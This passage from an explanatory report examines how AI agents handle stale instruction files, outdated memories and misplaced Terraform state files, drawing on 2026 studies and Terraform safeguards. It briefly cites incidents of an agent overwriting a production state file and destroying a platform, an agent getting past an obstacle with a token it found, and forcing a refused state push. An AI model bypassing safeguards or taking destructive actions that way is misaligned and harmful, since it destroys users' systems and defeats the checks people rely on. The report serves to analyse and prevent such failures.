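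Some broken rules don't describe a migration in progress. Another project banned a Go library from its business code, but that code used the library in 107 places both when the rule was new and at the end. The developers may have given up on the change, or they may want only new code to comply. An agent can't tell which from the instruction file and the code alone.

An instruction to prefer existing code is also risky where that code is bad. In one version of Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment, the standard required good practice and the code did the opposite, so agents wrote better code by following the standard. Following an instruction to prefer existing code would have meant copying its mistakes.

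Xu and Wu distinguish rules for the agent, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions of the code, which the agent can check. The distinction helps with a line such as "we use print for progress messages", but an agent can't tell from "Do not import Material UI" whether the code already complies. Ghimire and Damian suggest that teams write down the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. A note that Material UI is being phased out and still has 74 uses would resolve the apparent conflict between the rule and the code.

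The sentence's request for a report is useful whether the instruction file or the code is right, because a person who knows the project can then decide which to follow. Xu and Wu tested this request only together with the order to follow the code, so their results don't show what it would do alone. Claude Code's behavior without the sentence suggests that reporting by itself would not change which convention the agent uses. The order to follow the code makes most sense in a project with no migration under way. During a migration, it would need an exception for rules that describe a planned change, which Xu and Wu did not test.

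### Commands and paths that no longer work

A stale convention causes no error, since a program runs equally well whether it uses `print` or logging, but a stale path usually does because the folder is gone. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors using real outdated lines from three active projects.

The clearest example comes from pyflow, a tool for analyzing Python programs. Its AGENTS.md gives `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for running one group of tests. On 14 July 2026 the developers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds`. They have since edited AGENTS.md twice without correcting the command.

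The researchers planted a small bug in pyflow by reversing a condition, and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code, to fix it. They compared runs with the stale command, a corrected one and no command. In each case the agent searched for the fault, read the file and edited it. With the corrected command, it then confirmed the fix in one call.

With the stale command, pytest couldn't find the folder, ran no tests and exited with an error. But the agent had piped the output through `tail`, which shows only the last few lines. By default, a shell reports only whether the last program in such a chain succeeded, and `tail` had, so Claude Code recorded the call as successful. The output did show that no tests had run, and the agent needed two more attempts to check its fix. With no command in the file, it needed two calls in all. The fix was correct every time, so an evaluation of only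 the final code would have found no difference.

The full study had 22 bug-fixing tasks and 732 runs, split between Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On pyflow, agents used the stale path in 78 of the 80 runs that had the stale command. In 64 of those runs, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests. Haiku also often discarded the error messages, which made the failure harder to see. Agents still fixed the bug in 79 of 80 runs, the same number as with the corrected command.

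The other two projects show that agents don't use every stale line. In aghub, the instruction file listed certain code under a folder that no longer existed, and agents went there in 55 of 80 runs. They did so in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report described only a general area, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the file gave an old location for code that none of the tasks required, and no agent went there in 84 runs. Mehtiyev and colleagues conclude that a stale line matters when the task leads the agent to what the line describes. With only three projects, they can't separate the effect of the type of line from the effects of the project and its tasks.

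Sonnet made about 7.8 tool calls per run with pyflow's stale command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This small difference comes from an exploratory analysis and is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any effect. But each later session that runs the stale command can waste a few more calls until someone corrects it.

Agents used a stale path in 133 runs. They found the right place in 130 of them, typically within two calls, but mentioned the problem in the final reply in only 21 of the 133. No agent proposed correcting the line, and none edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The researchers had asked only for a bug fix, so agents might repair the file if asked.

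Correcting the outdated line worked better than deleting it. No agent used the old path after a correction, but after a deletion, agents still looked in aghub's old folder in 20 of 80 runs because they guessed it from how the code was organized. On pyflow, deleting the outdated command didn't save Sonnet any calls, since it then had to find out how to run the tests.

### Why the experiments disagree about the harm

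Xu and Wu, and Mohammadi and colleagues, found that stale rules led to worse or inconsistent code, while Mehtiyev and colleagues found almost no effect on the finished work. These results are compatible because the studies involved different kinds of errors. When an agent follows a stale convention, nothing fails at that moment, so the agent has no reason to reconsider and carries the outdated convention into the new code. When it follows a stale path, it can notice that the folder is missing and look elsewhere.

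The studies' designs also affect how often agents appear to follow a stale line. Xu and Wu built every task around choices that the instruction file covered, and Mohammadi and colleagues did much the same. Mehtiyev and colleagues planted bugs in real projects, where some tasks never needed the stale line. The 90.1% rate therefore covers only choices where the file and the code conflict, and how often those come up in ordinary programming is still unknown.

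Stale paths are easier to guard against, because a program can check whether a folder exists without deciding whether the instruction file or the code is right. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that harnesses should flag missing paths when they load an instruction file, and that agents should treat "no tests ran" as a failure, but they did not test either measure.

The agents recovered because the old folders were gone. If an instruction file gave the address of an old database that was still running, a command sent there would succeed, and the agent would get no error showing that the file was out of date.

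## Do agents stop using memories that have gone out of date?

Agents often keep using outdated memories, even when the newer information is in the prompt. In *STALE* (2026), Chao, Bai and colleagues found that the best language model they tested handled outdated memories correctly only 55.2% of the time. Unlike an instruction file, which changes when somebody edits it, a memory store grows as the agent adds notes from each session, so it can end up holding several versions of the same fact. Acting on the wrong version usually causes no error, as with a stale coding convention.

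### How an agent's memory works

The harness keeps an agent's notes between sessions. In a typical memory system, a model picks out facts from a conversation and writes each one to a database as a short entry. When a new request arrives, the system finds the entries that best match it and adds the top few, often five or ten, to the prompt. The model then uses them to answer.

The search usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A common way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is to take the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is close to 1 for texts about the same thing. The formula does not include when either text was written.

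Some errors enter memory when the system writes an entry. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an audit of two agents' memories after users had revised earlier decisions. One agent, Hermes, still held the outdated value in 27% to 47% of cases. The audit also covered suggestions that the user had never accepted, and 86% to 100% of those in memory were recorded as confirmed facts. Checking whether such an entry is still current would miss the error, because the entry was never true.

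### Why the old entry comes back

Suppose an agent stores "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A user then asks which team Sagan rides for now. Both entries name Sagan and a team, so they match the question about equally well, and small differences in wording decide which one the search ranks first. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as people's employers and countries' heads of government. The search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions.

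Sorting the two best matches by date raised the share of questions with the current version on top from 46.4% to 92.5%, but it didn't reliably improve the answers. GLM-4.6's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.7%, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. The prompt still included the old version beside the new one, and it didn't show the dates. When Murshed reversed the order of the entries, sorting by date helped Qwen instead of hurting it.

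Murshed also compared two memory systems that ranked the same entry first for any given question, and that entry was usually correct. One system had deleted the older versions, while the other still listed them further down. Qwen answered 98.3% of questions correctly when the older versions were deleted and 32.7% when they were still listed, while GLM answered 97.9% and 68.4% correctly. A measure of how often the search finds the right entry would have rated the two systems as equal.

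An outdated entry causes more errors than an irrelevant one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. With the current statement and three unrelated ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B each answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the current one. Accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every wrong answer was the outdated one.

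Part of that drop may come from models answering from their training, because the test's updates are invented and the outdated answers are often true in the real world. One update changes the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais to Thomas Kyd, so a model that answered "Beaumarchais" may have used what it learned in training rather than either statement. Murshed's facts are real, and Qwen2.5-14B could answer only 8.8% of the questions without any stored entries, so prior knowledge is a weaker explanation for Murshed's results.

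### Changes that nobody announces

The two entries about Sagan concern the same thing, but a new message can also make a memory out of date without mentioning its subject. In the main example from Chao and colleagues, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball. The second message doesn't refer to cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest commuting by bike that week.

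Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict. It occurs when a new message, together with general knowledge, rules out something an earlier message supported, and no later message explicitly withdraws the old information. The conflict can concern a single attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. It can also be a knock-on effect of a change to something else, as with the leg and the bike.

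The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios with the help of language models, had experts review them, and buried each one in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments). They tested each scenario in three ways, for 1,200 queries in all:

- **Direct question:** does the user still commute by bike?
- **False premise:** since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
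- **Ordinary request:** can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table shows the share of correct responses, with single-attribute conflicts before the slash and knock-on conflicts after it. CUPMEM, in the last row, is the researchers' own experimental memory system.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
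| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always recognized a change to a single attribute when asked about it, but when a request assumed the old information was still true, it went along with that assumption in 70% of the same scenarios. This is worrying because people seldom ask agents whether a record is current. They ask for work that assumes it is, as Grigorev did when he pointed Claude Code to his archive.

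Some of the knock-on scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the answer scored as correct is that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user could have been on a trip, and a careful assistant might ask whether they had moved. So the scores for single-attribute conflicts are safer evidence.

Adding a commercial or research memory system to GPT-4o-mini rarely helped. Four of the five that Chao and colleagues tried scored slightly below the model on its own, and the best, LightMem, reached 17.8%. LightMem retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the false-premise requests, but the model still failed 99% of those. The problem began when the new information arrived. LightMem had the old entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of those old entries as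 needing an update.

Agents that use tools have a similar problem. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved memories included the correct latest value in 55 of the harder test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

### An old note with a new date

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) studied what makes a model rely on an outdated note. It tested four sizes of Qwen3, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The study measured reliance, the probability that the model acts on the outdated value, and net harm, the drop in accuracy compared with having no memory. A model can rely heavily on an outdated note with little net harm if it would otherwise have been guessing.

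Each of the study's two suites has 150 scenarios. In the Benefit suite, the model needs the stored note to do the task, such as booking the user's "usual airline". Models relied on stale notes 92% to 100% of the time, which is unsurprising because nothing in the prompt contradicted them. The Safety suite is more informative because its prompts also contain a current, authoritative record, such as a calendar entry that puts a meeting in Room B when the old note gives Room A. The smallest model followed a plain stale note 19% of the time, and the other three almost never did.

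Hu and Ramachandran then varied four features of the stale note in all 16 combinations. They removed its "notes" label or kept it, dated it newer or older than the calendar entry, gave it an official-sounding source or a plain one, and placed it first or last. They calculated each feature's effect as average reliance in the eight combinations with it minus average reliance in the eight without it. The table gives the results in percentage points.

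| Change to the stale note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label removed | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Dated newer than the truth | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

The false date had by far the largest effect on the two bigger models. Dating the stale note one day newer was enough, and a later date added little. In the most misleading version of the test, the 8-billion-parameter model followed the stale note every time. It could read the dates correctly, which may be why the false one misled it, since following the newer of two records is usually sensible.

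Such dates can arise without any deception, as when an agent's new notes include the bookshop's customer count from March. A memory system that stamps each entry with the time it was written would give a new date to any old fact that comes up again in conversation.

The study's largest model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading agents, so the trend across sizes may not continue in larger models. The researchers also supplied the calendar entry as text in the prompt, so the study can't show whether an agent able to query the calendar again would have done so. Results from three models in Meta's Llama family partly supported the findings. The false date had a large effect on the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions, but the reversal in the effect of position did not recur.

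### Do newer models do better?

Agents seem better at noticing that memories conflict than at responding to the conflict, though there is less evidence about how they respond. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on memories that contradict each other with no way to settle which is right. All five were better at spotting and explaining the conflict than at lowering their confidence or asking the user. Model size alone may not help. In *Supersede* (2026), a larger model did not close the gap in updating memories, but training partly closed it.

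*Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) tested whether a model can tell that a memory store holds something outdated before it reads any entries. The model saw only a summary, which gave the number of active, replaced, cancelled and expired entries and a list of topics. One question was what to expect on the user's next trip to the Brazil Carnival. In one version the trip was on, in another the user had cancelled it, and a third had no record of it. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 scored the store with the outdated entry higher than the store with a valid one in 86% to 88% of such pairs. A simple program that compared the question with the topic names did so in 78%. When the summary also named the topics of cancelled and expired entries, the program reached 91% and Opus 5 94%.

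The quality of the summary therefore mattered at least as much as the model. Mullick and Tüzün had written the good summaries from their answer key. When they replaced these with the information that one memory system, FR-Bank, records about its entries, Haiku 4.5's score fell from 0.82 to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing, and the simple program's score fell to 0.59. They did not report this test for the stronger models, but a stronger model can't recover a cancellation that the store never recorded.

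### Revising old entries when new ones arrive

When new information comes in, CUPMEM uses a model to compare it with existing entries and decide whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. The system also searches related areas of the user's life for entries that may be indirectly affected. For example, if the user reports an injury, it checks entries about commuting. The model that later answers the user may rely only on active entries, and if a request assumes something stale, the system blocks that assumption.

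This raised GPT-4o-mini from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the biggest gain on false premises. But on ordinary requests, CUPMEM reached only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without it. Marking the cycling entry stale doesn't ensure that the model will think of the broken leg when it plans a commute. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from adding a step that works out the current state, which raised accuracy by 32 to 67 points across six memory and search systems. Between 15 and 32 of those points came from the structure, and the rest from giving the model more context.

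Revision works only if the system recognizes that two entries concern the same fact. In Murshed's test, a rule that replaced any sufficiently similar entry put the current version first for 85.9% of questions when every entry used a person's full name. The figure fell to 51.3% when later entries used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Matching names by approximate spelling, in both the entries and the question, raised it to 83.1%.

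Memory systems also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. Murshed ran one such system, Graphiti, on 150 of the facts. It correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced entries as invalid, but its default search doesn't use the marks. When the search did use them, correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. A later release of another system, Mem0, dropped the step that compares new entries with old ones.

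Deleting or rewriting old entries risks losing unrelated facts. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model edits the stored entries closest to each new one. With GLM-4.6 making the edits, answers were 98% correct. With the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, the method also deleted facts about people the new entry didn't mention, and searches returned no version of 13.3% of the facts. Marking an entry as replaced keeps a record that someone can restore.

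### Following a change through to its consequences

In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose storing the links between memories. Suppose an agent has suggested a restaurant near a user's home in Sydney, and a dinner plan depends on that suggestion. If the user moves to San Francisco, PACMI marks the Sydney entry as superseded. It then follows the links, marks the suggestion as needing verification and keeps the dinner plan only as history. Entries with no link to the old address stay active, even if their wording is similar.

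On 300 questions, PACMI made three errors and the best alternative made 29. Almost all of this advantage came from questions with a false premise, which PACMI checks for in a separate step. Removing that step cut accuracy from 99% to 83%. Removing propagation, which the system is named after, raised the errors from three to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each test had six old memories, and five entries fitted in the prompt, so the model usually saw the new information anyway. The researchers also supplied the links, which a working system would have to infer from text.

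*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) makes a better argument for tracking dependencies. Suppose an agent has a note that a report is safe to publish, but the report relied on a dataset that its owner has since withdrawn. If the search returns the note but nothing about the dataset, the agent gets the same prompt it would get if the dataset were still good. It must therefore make the same decision in both cases, or choose with the same odds. Unless it checks the dataset again, it will either publish a bad report or hold back a good one. Better reasoning can't help, because the prompt doesn't show whether the dataset was withdrawn.

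PACMI's results also show that overwriting old entries makes questions about the past harder to answer. A comparison system that let a model rewrite entries in place answered only 42% of these questions correctly, against 100% for PACMI.

### Letting ordinary code choose the newest entry

If every entry has a reliable version number, a program can pick the entry with the highest number. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested this on numbered lists of facts in which later statements replace earlier ones. When GPT-4o-mini read ten retrieved statements and answered directly, it was right 67.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78.0% when the model instead listed every statement that matched the question and code chose the newest.

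When the model itself chose from the list, it scored 76.0%, only two points below the code, so the results don't strongly support the title of an early version of the paper, *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. Most of the gain came with separating the search for candidates from the choice between them, although other settings changed at the same time. On 45 questions from realistic chat histories, the method did no better than direct answers (26 correct against 29). One of those questions was about the previous value, which code that always returns the newest can't provide.

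The numbered lists also make simple rules look more effective than they are. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a program that uses no language model and keeps the last statement about each fact. It answered 80.25% of the benchmark's 800 questions. For another 67, the official answer depends on a statement that the list has replaced. One list changes the capital of India from New Delhi to Grosseto, yet the official answer is New Delhi. Most of these 67 questions require several steps, so they hardly affect Reddy and Challaram's figures for single facts.

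A newest-wins rule also assumes that the latest writer is right, which is doubtful when several agents share a memory. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes fixed rules that can leave a dispute open. Compared with newest-wins, these rules cut wrong overwrites by 67.8% on one test and 45.3% on another, but settled fewer disputes. Before a consequential action, leaving a dispute open is better than settling it wrongly, because the agent then has a reason to check.

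### Adding dates and labels

The easiest remedy is to leave both versions in the prompt and show where each came from and when. In Murshed's test, showing the year brought Qwen2.5-14B to 95.9% with no other change to the memory system. When Hu and Ramachandran added accurate times and sources to both records, accuracy rose from 41% to 95% for their 8-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 79% for their smallest. Removing the stale note before the model saw it gave 95% to 100% accuracy at every model size. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect on these small models, but a similar sentence from Xu and Wu worked well on Claude Code and Codex.

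Dates help only if they record when a fact was true, since a false date was the most effective way to mislead the larger models. It is therefore safer for the system to mark replaced entries and show them only for questions about the past. If it can't tell which entry is right, it can show both with their dates and sources.

### Changes that never reach the memory

All these remedies need a newer record to compare with the old one. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) deals with cases where none exists. In one, an agent has learned a contact's phone number, and someone then reassigns the number to another person in the database, but no message or log entry mentions the change. The agent's memory is consistent and correctly dated but wrong, and only a fresh query to the database can reveal that. Without one, the agent will give an outdated answer to a user who asks for the number or,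 more seriously, send money to a stranger if it uses the number for a payment.

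## How can an agent tell that a file is old or describes another system?

An agent gets the strongest evidence about a file by querying the live system that the file describes. Before doing that, it can do easier checks on the file's name and date, a hash of its contents, and any version number or history identifier stored inside it. Each check catches some files that are old or describe another system, but misses others.

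### Names and dates

A file's name is the weakest signal, because people can name a file anything. Terraform calls its local state file terraform.tfstate in every project, so the name doesn't distinguish a production state file from a test one.

The modification date shows only when a program last wrote the file, and tools that move files handle it differently. An ordinary copy on Linux gets a new date unless the user asks to keep the old one. By default, GNU tar, a standard archiving program, gives each unpacked file the date recorded in the archive, according to GNU's *Options Used by ‘--extract’*. A file that reached the folder a minute ago may therefore have last year's date. The `--touch` option gives it the time of unpacking instead.

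Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, doesn't store file dates, as Narebski (2010) confirmed on its mailing list. After someone clones (downloads) a project, every file has the date of the download. Wolfe (2018), in *Git enhancement request*, asked for the date of the last commit instead. Git works this way because build tools depend on it, according to the Git FAQ, which Backes (2018) cites in *Git should preserve modification times at least on request*. These tools recompile code when the source file is newer than the compiled version. If Git restored an old date along with an old version of the source, the tool wouldn't recompile it and would leave the wrong program in place.

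A CLAUDE.md written three years ago has today's modification date if a developer cloned the project this morning. The date of the last commit that changed the file is more informative, and a tool called *git warp time* copies those dates onto the files. It needs the project's full history, though. In a shallow clone, which contains only recent commits, every file appears at least as new as the oldest of those commits. Even a correct commit date shows only when somebody last edited the file, not whether its contents are still correct.

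Unpacking an archive can also destroy the file an agent would want to compare. The GNU tar manual warns that tar replaces files of the same name even if the ones on disk are newer. The options `--keep-newer-files` and `--keep-old-files` prevent this. For archives from untrusted sources, the manual recommends listing the contents first and unpacking into a new folder. This is good practice with trusted archives too, since the archive that overwrote Grigorev's state file was his own. Agents can also run tar with `--compare`, which reports how archived files differ from those on disk without changing either.

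### Content hashes

A hash function turns a file's contents into a short string. Identical contents always give the same string, and different contents almost certainly give different ones. An agent can record a file's hash when it first reads the file and compute it again before acting. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed since the agent read it.

A hash can't show which of two versions is newer, or whether either is right. The bookshop's March export has the same hash in December as it had in March, however many customers have joined since. A legitimate change also produces a new hash. Terraform rewrites its state file whenever it builds or removes something, so an agent that treated every new hash as a sign of trouble would stop after each successful run.

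Hashes are more useful when combined with a version number. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, numbers each version of a state file. HashiCorp documents an error for uploading a file that has the same number as the stored version but a different hash. In that case, two people have probably changed the same version separately, and accepting the upload would erase one person's record.

### Terraform's serial and lineage

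Terraform stores two values in each state file for comparing it with others. HashiCorp's *State Storage and Locking* defines the serial as a number that only goes up, and the lineage as a unique identifier that Terraform assigns when it creates a state. Terraform generates the lineage at random and copies it unchanged into every later version of the state. It raises the serial each time it saves a version with new contents. A run that changes nothing leaves both values alone, so a state file with serial 41 could be an hour old or two years old.

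An agent can compare serials only between files with the same lineage, where the higher serial marks the later version. Files with different lineages belong to separate histories, so a file with serial 41 isn't necessarily more recent than one with serial 12.

Terraform checks lineage and serial before carrying out a saved plan. According to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the plan file includes both values from the snapshot it was based on. `terraform apply` fetches the latest snapshot and continues only if its lineage and serial exactly match those in the plan.

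Suppose two operators at the bookshop, Ana and Ben, both work from a state with serial 41. Ana wants to add a server and Ben wants to remove an old disk.

| Step | Serial in the plan | Latest serial in the state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana saves a plan | 41 | 41 | Plan saved |
| Ben saves a plan | 41 | 41 | Plan saved |
| Ana applies her plan | 41 | 41 | Terraform adds the server and saves serial 42 |
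| Ben applies his plan | 41 | 42 | Error: "Saved plan is stale" |

Ben has to make a new plan from serial 42, which includes Ana's server. Without the check, his run could have saved a state based on serial 41, with no record of that server. Terraform rejects Ben's plan even though the disk is unrelated to the server. If somebody had replaced the whole state with another project's, the lineages would differ and Ben would see a different error, "Saved plan does not match the given state".

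Terraform's check for stale plans works only if the serial numbers are right. Until February 2023, a new state in remote storage started at serial 0, whereas a local one started higher. If the first run of a saved plan failed partway through, Terraform would accept the same plan again and could overwrite the newer state, presumably because the plan's serial was also 0. *make remote state initial behavior the same as local state* (yardbirdsax, 2023) fixed this bug. The check can also wrongly reject a plan, which is a safer error. kansberry got the stale-plan error when an earlier run had changed nothing, and nobody in the thread worked out why.

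Neither value reflects changes made outside Terraform. If a colleague deletes the bookshop's old disk through the cloud provider's website, the serial stays at 42, and a plan saved from serial 42 still passes.

### When Terraform refuses to replace a state file

The command `terraform state push` replaces the existing state file with an uploaded one. HashiCorp's *terraform state push command* describes two safety checks, on the lineage and the serial. The table shows further cases from HashiCorp's code for Terraform 1.5.7.

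| Existing state at the destination | Result of the push |
|---|---|
| Empty or missing | Accepted |
| Different lineage | Refused |
| Same lineage, higher serial | Refused |
| Same lineage, same serial, different contents | Refused |
| Same lineage, same serial, same contents | Accepted |
| Same lineage, lower serial | Accepted |
| No lineage in one or both files | Accepted |

The `-force` option turns both checks off. If an agent adds `-force` after a refusal, it loses the only warning it would get. The agent at PocketOS got past an obstacle in a similar way, by using a token it had found.

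Terraform's lineage check helps detect when a state file belongs to another system. Early versions of Terraform required users to give the state's location on the command line, and a reply to coolbreeze in *Importance of 'lineage' in Terraform state file* explains that the check caught people who were about to overwrite the production state with the staging state. This mistake is rarer now because projects usually keep the location in their configuration.

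A matching lineage doesn't prove that a file describes the right system, because copying a state file also copies its lineage. In sc250024's thread *Terraform state schema*, one user describes splitting an overgrown state by copying the file several times and removing different resources from each copy. All the copies had the same lineage, so he had to give each a new one by hand. Otherwise, Terraform could have accepted one project's state in place of another's whenever its serial was higher. The thread also contains a warning that lineage and serial are internal details of Terraform and could change in a later version.

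### How Databricks automated the lineage check

A bug in the command-line tool of Databricks, a data-processing company, shows why a version number alone is not enough. The tool used Terraform to deploy bundles, which are packages of code and settings. It kept one copy of the state on the user's computer and another in the Databricks workspace. Before each deployment, it chose the local copy unless the remote one had a higher serial (version number).

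That rule works if both copies belong to the same deployment. But a developer could use one folder for two deployments by logging in as a different user, pointing the bundle at another workspace or changing the path where it was stored. The tool could then use the first deployment's local state for the second. *Use local Terraform state only when lineage match* (shreyas-goenka, 2024) proposed the fix on 10 July 2024, and Databricks merged it eight days later.

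The new code compares lineages first and compares serials only if the lineages match. In one test from Databricks' code for the fix, the local file has lineage "bbbb" and serial 10, and the remote file has lineage "aaaa" and serial 5. The old rule would have kept the local file because its serial is higher. The new code replaces it with the remote file. It does the same if the local file has no lineage, and stops with an error if the remote file has none, which is stricter than `terraform state push`.

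That version still had one gap. If the workspace contained no state file, the tool used the local one without checking its lineage, so that developers could move a bundle to a new path. A developer who switched to an empty workspace would carry over the old deployment's state, because the tool had nothing to compare it with and could not tell a deliberate move from a mistake.

Microsoft's *Migrate to the direct deployment engine* describes a newer Databricks engine that users can choose instead of the Terraform one. The fix is still a good model for agents because the check runs on every deployment, even when no one suspects a problem.

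### Confirming which system a command will reach

An agent can use a read-only query to check the live system's current state without changing anything. If the agent at the bookshop counts the customers in the live database and gets 5,000, it knows that an export with 4,800 is incomplete. However, the result describes whichever system the query reached. If the agent had connected to the test database, it would have counted 40 customers and drawn the wrong conclusion, even though the result was current.

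The agent first has to confirm the target, beginning with the account. In *How can I verify which AWS account CDKTF/Terraform is targeting during plan?*, CodegeassBala explains that Terraform uses the AWS account the user is logged in to when the configuration doesn't specify one. A reply gives two remedies. The `aws_caller_identity` data source looks up the account number, which Terraform can print in the plan. The `allowed_account_ids` setting lists the permitted accounts, and Terraform stops with an error if the login belongs to any other. The setting is safer for agents because it works even if nobody reads the plan.

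Either check needs an expected account number from a source other than the agent's current login, such as the user's request or a setting that the agent can't edit. If the agent fills in the list from that login, the check will always pass.

Many small companies run their test and production systems in one account, so the agent may have to check the environment as well as the account. Labels such as "staging" help, but people assign them by hand and can get them wrong, as with filenames. The contents are better evidence, since a database with real customers and orders from this morning is almost certainly in use, whatever its label.

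The agent can check the identifier of each object it means to change. Two databases in different environments can both have the name "bookshop", but an identifier such as i-abcd1234 belongs to a single server. Looking it up may show the server's creation date, its labels and the other systems that depend on it. The agent can then compare the identifiers in its command with a list of the objects the user wants to delete. That list must not come from the suspect file, because everything in a misplaced production state file really exists.

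### What refresh and drift detection reveal

Terraform can query the live system by refreshing, but HashiCorp's *terraform refresh command* explains that the command also updates the state file to match what it finds. If the login is wrong, Terraform may find none of the objects, treat them all as deleted and remove them from the state. The servers keep running, but Terraform no longer has a record of them, as on Grigorev's new laptop.

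HashiCorp has deprecated the `terraform refresh` command because it saves the result without asking for confirmation. `terraform apply -refresh-only` shows the differences and waits for confirmation, and `terraform plan -refresh-only` only shows them. If a whole system seems to have vanished, an agent should check its login and account before accepting the result, because "not found" can also mean that the query went to the wrong place.

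HCP Terraform's drift detection can also compare the live objects with the configuration on a schedule and alert the team if they no longer agree. HashiCorp's *Health* gives the example of a teammate who changes a storage bucket's settings through the cloud provider's website, so they conflict with the configuration.

Drift detection reports only what HashiCorp calls configuration drift, where an outside change conflicts with the configuration. It doesn't report state drift, where an outside change leaves the configuration valid but makes the state file out of date. If the bookshop's configuration doesn't specify how long to keep logs and someone changes that setting by hand, there is no alert. HashiCorp's *Continuous validation* adds that the feature can't detect objects created entirely outside Terraform. If a colleague sets up a second database by hand, it won't appear in any drift report,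 so a clean report doesn't mean that Terraform's records list everything in the account.

No alert may also mean that no check took place. HCP Terraform pauses the checks after a run fails or someone cancels it, and resumes them only after a successful run. The checks are therefore off when the state file is most likely to be wrong. HCP Terraform also cancels a check in progress when a new run starts, so a busy project may seldom complete one. An agent should look at the date of the last completed check as well as its result.

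Neither a refresh nor drift detection can show that the state file is the wrong one for the folder. Terraform treats each object in a state file as belonging only to that file's configuration, according to a reply in the forum thread *What can cause terraform to "forget" that it's already managing a resource?*. If two state files list the same database, both can pass a refresh, and running `terraform destroy` with either one will delete the database.

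### Could these checks have saved the course platform?

Grigorev's post and his Rootly interview don't give the lineage or serial of either state file involved in the DataTalks.Club deletion, so any answer is an inference from how Terraform works.

Terraform had no state file on the new laptop, so it would have generated a new lineage when it began to build the duplicates. The archived file came from the old computer, where the platform's history began much earlier, and would have had a different lineage. Comparing the two lineages would probably have exposed the swap. Comparing only the serials could have made things worse. The laptop's file was minutes or hours old and probably had a low serial, while the production file had been through many more changes. Under the old Databricks rule, the production file would have counted as newer.

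Terraform never compared the two state files, because the agent replaced one with the other by unpacking an archive. If the agent had used `terraform state push`, the command should have refused the archived file because its lineage differed from the current file's, unless the agent forced the push or the interrupted run had left an empty state.

`terraform destroy` would not have caught the swap either, because it makes a fresh plan from whatever state file is in the folder, so the plan always matches the state. If the agent had saved a plan to destroy the duplicates before it unpacked the archive, applying that plan afterward should have failed with the error about a plan that does not match the state. A plan saved after the swap would have passed that check and included the production database in its deletions.

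Checking the AWS account number would probably not have helped either, because Grigorev seems to have run both projects in one account, so the number would have been the same for the duplicates and the course platform.

The agent could easily have compared the lineages itself by running `terraform state pull`, which prints the current state, including its lineage and serial. If it had noted the lineage when the cleanup began and checked again just before `destroy`, it would have seen a different value. This would not have shown which file was right, since Grigorev did eventually need the production state back on his laptop. But it would have been a reason to stop and compare the identifiers in the state file with the list of duplicates it had already drawn up from AWS.

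## What can signatures and origin records prove?

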